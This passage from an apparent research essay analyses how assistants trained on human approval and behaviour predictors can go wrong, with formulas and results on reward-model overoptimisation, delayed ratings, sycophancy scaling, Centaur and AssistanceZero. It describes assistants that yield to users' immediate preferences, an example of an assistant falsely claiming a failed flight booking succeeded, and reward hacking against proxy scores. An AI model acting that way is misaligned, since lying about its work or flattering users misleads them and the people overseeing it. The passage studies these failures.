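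Developers could also let an assistant keep its personal knowledge but train it on how things turn out for the user instead of on immediate approval. Kelley and Riedl tested assistants on conflicts between a long-term goal and an immediate preference, such as a user who wants to avoid injury but also wants extreme workouts. Over ten rounds of argument, the assistants gave in to the immediate preference increasingly often. Adding a profile made no significant difference, but arguments based on the user's personal experience multiplied the odds of giving in by about 4.6. Training on whether users avoided injury, instead of on immediate approval, would remove the reward for giving in.

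Asking for ratings later is a simple way to move towards such a target. Suppose a flight booking has failed. Users give −0.5 to an assistant that admits this, whether they rate it before or after the trip. They give +1 to one that claims success, but would change this to −1 on reaching the airport. If a share s of users change their rating, lying gets an average rating of 1 − 2s, so honesty is rated higher only if s is above 75%. If developers count only ratings given after the trip, honesty is rated higher however few users respond.

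Delay helps only if users have discovered the harm by the time they rate the answer. Someone who starts smoking on an assistant's advice may still be pleased a month later. If developers kept the early ratings of users who never gave a later one, an assistant that could recognise those users in advance would still gain by lying to them.

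## Does scaling human models enlarge the errors?

Unlike asking for ratings later, scaling usually doesn't change the link between behaviour and values. Developers instead train a larger network on more behaviour, or search harder for whatever the network scores highly. A short calculation shows when scaling makes a wrong link more harmful.

### Choosing the item with the highest forecast

Suppose a platform has n items and shows the one with the highest forecast. Each item has a behaviour score b, such as how long people will watch it, and a value v, which is what it is really worth to them. The platform sees only its forecast of b. The average value of the chosen item depends on these quantities:

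- a is the correlation between the forecast and the behaviour, so it measures predictive accuracy.
- corr(v, b) is the correlation between value and behaviour. It is positive if people tend to spend longer on what is good for them, and negative if they tend to do the opposite.
- m_n is the expected maximum of n random draws from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1). It is 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.
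- σ_v is the standard deviation of value across items.

If the forecast, behaviour and value are jointly normal, the average item has a value of 0, and the forecast's errors are unrelated to value, then

expected value of the chosen item = σ_v × corr(v, b) × a × m_n

The formula follows in three steps:

1. The highest of n forecasts is on average m_n standard deviations above the mean forecast.
2. An item's expected behaviour is a standard deviations above the mean for every standard deviation in its forecast, so the chosen item's behaviour is on average a × m_n standard deviations above the mean.
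3. Each standard deviation of behaviour comes with corr(v, b) standard deviations of value on average. Multiplying by σ_v converts the result into units of value.

Suppose a platform chooses from 100 items, with σ_v = 1 and corr(v, b) = −0.3. If its accuracy improves from 0.5 to 0.9, the chosen item's behaviour score rises from 1.25 to 2.26 standard deviations above average. The platform looks much more successful on that measure, but the item's value to the user falls from −0.38 to −0.68. With a correlation of +0.3, the same improvement raises the value from 0.38 to 0.68. Greater accuracy amplifies the effect of the correlation in either direction, as it did for the two feeds in Kleinberg and colleagues' two-systems model.

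### A link that holds only up to a point

A link can also change sign. Watching for somewhat longer than usual may be a sign that a video is good, while watching for hours may be a sign that someone can't stop. Suppose that b has a standard normal distribution and

v = b − 0.4b²

The table gives the average value of the item with the highest forecast. This value rises with b up to 1.25, then falls, and is negative when b is above 2.5. A randomly chosen item is worth −0.4 on average.

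| Accuracy (a) | 10 items | 100 items | 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.43 | 0.08 | −0.60 |
| 1 | 0.45 | −0.08 | −1.01 |

With 100 items, better forecasts help until accuracy reaches about 0.57, and then they do harm. With 10 items they always help, because even perfect forecasts rarely lead to an extreme item. With 1,000 items, harm begins at an accuracy of about 0.42. A team could therefore test a better predictor on a small catalogue, correctly find that it benefits users, and then harm them by using it on a large one.

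### What the calculation leaves out

The formula assumes that the forecast's errors are unrelated to value. Suppose that behaviour is usefulness plus temptation, b = u + t, and value is usefulness minus temptation, v = u − t, where u and t are independent standard normal variables. Behaviour and value are then uncorrelated, so the formula implies that accuracy makes no difference. But two predictors with the same accuracy, 0.71, can give opposite results. When choosing from 100 items, a predictor that has learned to recognise only usefulness will pick an item worth 2.51 on average, and one that has learned to recognise only temptation will pick an item worth −2.51 on average.

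The order in which a predictor learns things therefore matters as much as its accuracy. Lerman argues that impulsive reactions are easier to predict, which would mean that a predictor learns temptation first, but nobody has established this for platforms in general.

The calculation also assumes bell curves, which have few extreme values. A reward model that gives a top score to one worthless answer in a thousand doesn't fit this assumption. The calculation doesn't account for users who leave, creators who adapt to the ranking, or a system that asks a question when it is unsure.

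### Four changes called scaling

| Change | Effect in the formula |
|---|---|
| More data on behaviour | Raises a |
| A larger predictor | Raises a |
| More options to choose from | Raises m_n |
| Stronger optimisation, such as longer training against a reward model | Pushes further towards high forecasts, much as a larger n would |

None of these alters corr(v, b). They also differ in how much a given increase achieves. *LUMOS* (2025), which describes a network for predicting users' behaviour, reports that doubling the training data cut the prediction loss by about 3.3%. Its figures imply that each doubling of network size cut the loss by about 10%. Searching 1,000 options instead of 100 raises m_n by 29%.

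Accuracy also has a ceiling, set by what the predictor can observe. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness:

completeness = (error of a naive model − error of the model) / (error of the naive model − lowest possible error)

In several laboratory settings, such as putting a price on a simple lottery, standard economic models already predict behaviour almost as well as their inputs allow, so a larger network with the same inputs can't do much better. Researchers who want better predictions have to measure something new. One of Liang's examples is how the experimenter presented the lottery, which can change what people choose without changing what they value. Like the radiologists' working hours, this variable could help a learner that separates its effect from people's preferences, but mislead one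 that treats every choice as a preference.

### Larger reward models and harder optimisation

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, varied all four. To avoid the cost of human raters, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true value of each answer. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Finally, they optimised a language model against each small reward model.

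As the optimisation became stronger, the small reward model's score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N sampling, the gold score followed

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the optimised answers and the original ones. For best-of-N this divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, so it is 3.6 for 100 answers and 5.9 for 1,000. The constant α measures the early gain and β measures how quickly it turns into a loss. The score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it is α²/(4β). If α stays the same, halving β doubles the highest score and allows the system to go twice as far before the score starts to fall. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still worked for 60,000.

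Larger reward models had a smaller β and led to higher gold scores. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, no reward model predicted much better than chance. There was weak evidence that reward models with the same prediction loss were equally robust, whether their accuracy came from size or data. A language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion.

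These results are evidence against a general claim that better predictors enlarge errors. But the gold model both supplied the labels and defined the truth, so the link between labels and truth was perfect by construction. The selection formula also implies that accuracy should help in that case.

The formula can't explain why the gold score eventually fell. Gao and colleagues show that if the small model's errors were independent and normal, the gold score would always rise with the small model's score. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. A reward model might learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. This is a fault in the predictor, and scale reduces it. Gao and colleagues name the gap between raters' labels and what people really want as a separate source of over-optimisation, and as the main limitation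 of their study.

Over-optimisation also happens without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also describes methods such as direct preference optimisation. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

### How much does more data buy?

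Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from the same kind of selection problem, in which the rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws. Their upper limit is

gain in reward ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

Here σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, K is the permitted divergence from the original language model, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The data term arises because M comparisons can involve at most 2M answers, the system has no information about any others, and the expected maximum of n normal draws is at most √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the mean.

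Returns from extra comparisons diminish quickly. If p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. Aouad and colleagues also conclude that developers should increase K roughly in line with ln(pM). Developers who increase it more slowly miss possible gains, and those who increase it faster risk over-optimising.

They tested the rule with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and predictors of 0.6 to 4 billion, which chose among as many as 8,192 answers. As M grew from 600 to 300,000, the best gain each predictor achieved rose roughly in line with √(ln M). The pattern persisted when they randomly reversed a third of the labels, although for the smallest predictor ln M fitted about as well as √(ln M).

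The gold model's judgements were again correct by definition. If the reward behind the labels instead had a correlation of −0.3 with what is good for the user, and the predictors' errors were unrelated to the user's good, the user's expected loss would be proportional to the gain in reward. The extra data would then raise the limit on the harm by the same 37%. The experiments don't test this, but this calculation suggests that more data would increase the harm from a wrong link slowly.

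### Fifteen million votes

In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) used labels from real people to train reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The training data were about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote answers up or down. The effects of scale depended on the test.

| Test | Effect of more training data |
|---|---|
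| Spotting planted errors and irrelevant answers | Steady improvement at every size |
| Picking the correct answer in mathematics, coding and other subjects | The 72B model improved throughout, the 7B model got worse on some hard tests, and the 1.5B model didn't generalise |
| Matching the preferences of people or GPT-4 | No lasting improvement, and sometimes a decline |

Scale also reduced a bias toward longer answers. Early in training, the reward model was right 82% of the time when voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of the time when they preferred the shorter one. Accuracy when voters preferred the shorter answer rose steadily with training, while accuracy when they preferred the longer one held up. Votes correlated positively with length, but the reward models' predictions correlated with it more strongly. That stronger correlation tended to weaken as the models and the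 data grew.

Small predictors thus exaggerated the voters' preference for long answers, and larger ones corrected the exaggeration. This is good evidence that scale can remove errors that a predictor adds. Scale wouldn't remove the preference itself, because a perfect predictor of votes would favour long answers as much as the voters do. If voters sometimes mistake length for thoroughness, its predictions would reproduce that mistake.

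The poor results on preference tests have a similar explanation. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters judge answers differently from the people or models whose judgments those tests use. When they adjusted for length and formatting, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most of these tests, though more training data still didn't help.

They also used the reward models to choose the best of 256 answers. On Arena Hard, where the AI grader is instructed to favour concise answers, the 72B model's choices kept improving until it had trained on about 10 million pairs. On Alpaca Eval, where the grader tends to favour long answers, its choices were best after only 0.6 million pairs. Whether training the same reward model on more pairs appeared to help or hurt therefore depended on the grader.

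### Model size and flattery

Early evidence suggested that larger language models were more sycophantic. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave models short biographies of users, followed by questions on subjects such as politics and philosophy. Larger models more often gave the answer that matched the user's views, even before any training on human ratings. This makes sense for a network trained to predict text, since people who describe themselves as conservative usually go on to express conservative opinions.

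Later results don't show a simple rise in errors with model size. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests, a profile of the user increased inappropriate agreement most in GPT-4o Mini and hardly at all in Claude 4.6 Opus. These assistants differ in training as well as size, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of either. Plausibly, size improves a model's ability to tell what a person would like to hear, while training determines how the model uses that ability.

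### General predictors of human behaviour

Most models of human behaviour cover one task, but *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, which covers many. Centaur is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 70B, further trained on Psych-101, a written record of 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. The table gives the typical probability (a geometric mean) that each model assigned to the choices people made.

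| Model | New participants in familiar experiments | An unfamiliar game with three slot machines |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur | 64% | 66% |
| Llama without the extra training | 56% | 54% |
| Specialised psychological models | 57% | 38% |

Centaur also predicted choices in logical reasoning, a field missing from its training data, better than Llama did. A smaller version with 8 billion parameters was nearly as good on familiar experiments but less reliable on unfamiliar ones.

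Better average prediction doesn't guarantee a better model of people's mistakes. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, tested 85 language models trained with different amounts of computation, and then 35 larger ones. Predictions of survey answers and of choices in Psych-101 generally improved with scale. However, scale did not bring the models closer to human biases such as risk aversion, or to people's habit of applying what they learn about rewards in one task to related tasks. When the researchers trained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters further on these tasks, the larger ones still did not do noticeably better than the smaller ones.

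This is a serious limitation for a preference learner, which has to account for how people depart from their own goals. It also raises the question of whether a cautious gambler is making a mistake or simply dislikes risk, which is impossible to determine from any amount of data on choices.

Critics doubt that Centaur explains behaviour at all. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's choices is a sign that a model shares their mental processes. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour without cognition and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. However, in a test based on economic games, Centaur predicted people's choices with 64% accuracy but an artificial player's with only 35%. This shows that its training made it specific to people, but it doesn't show that Centaur works the way people do.

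Binz and colleagues use Centaur to improve simpler theories. In one experiment, people chose between two products using ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. A language model generated a rule to describe their behaviour, in which people choose the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Centaur correctly predicted some choices that this rule got wrong, and in all of them people had followed a more reliable expert against the majority. When the researchers replaced the strict rule with a weighted average, the simple theory fitted the choices as well as Centaur did. An accurate predictor can help people find faults in a link assumption, but they still have to decide whether a habit it reveals reflects a preference or a mistake.

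The other use Binz and colleagues propose is planning experiments. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) applies the approach to how people understand computer code. None of these uses involves inferring what people value.

A model like Centaur could in principle supply the likelihood that Bayes' rule needs. The instructions in many of the experiments specify what earns points, so an engineer could write one set of instructions for each candidate reward function and use Centaur to estimate how likely the observed behaviour is under each. Like other learners trained on games played for points, a reward learner built this way would rely on people behaving the same way outside the game. It would also inherit any weakness in how Centaur represents human biases.

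### Choosing a human model by the assistant it produces

Developers can also judge a human model by how useful an assistant becomes after training with it. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) does this with an assistance game, in which a person and an assistant share a reward function that only the person knows at first. The person builds a house in a version of Minecraft from a blueprint that the assistant can't see. The assistant has to work out from the person's actions which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible designs the blueprint shows, and help to build it.

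Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight human models. Two pursue reward without using data on how real players behave. Three imitate recordings of five players, and three combine imitation with planning towards the finished house. The table shows both reward-seeking models and the most accurate model from each of the other two types.

| Human model | Typical probability given to a real player's next action | Share of the house it builds alone in 20 minutes |
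|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking, without planning | 0.0005% | 100% |
| Reward-seeking, with planning | 0.1% | 100% |
| Imitation | 15% | 71% |
| Imitation and planning | 14% | 91% |
| Real players | | 95% |

The researchers trained an assistant with each model and tested it with the others. They judged the assistants by how much of the house was complete and how few actions the simulated person needed. The models that combined imitation with planning generally produced the best assistants. The reward-seeking models, which were by far the worst predictors, produced the worst.

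The model that best predicted the next action was therefore not the best human model for training an assistant. The imitation model's small errors seem to accumulate over a long game, so it falls behind real players. Planning seems to prevent this. When Laidlaw and colleagues gave planning less influence, the combined model's predictions became slightly more accurate, but it built more slowly than real players, so they kept the less accurate version.

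This result only weakly supports the thesis. The combined model was worse at predicting single actions but better at predicting how a whole game would go, and that improvement led to the better assistant. The link was also close to correct, since the players were told to build what the blueprint showed. The result is stronger evidence that developers should choose a measure of accuracy that suits the assistant's task.

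Better algorithms for these games won't remove the need for a good human model. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) describes methods like AssistanceZero as effective in practice but lacking a proof that they find the best solution, and proposes learning methods for games based on communication. But even an assistant proven optimal for a simulated person may work poorly with a real one.

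Laidlaw and colleagues had 16 real players try an assistant trained with the combined model in the table. The players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. Real players didn't try assistants trained with the other seven human models, so the ranking of the human models depends on simulated players. Three of those simulated players used the same mixture of imitation and planning as the top-ranked models.
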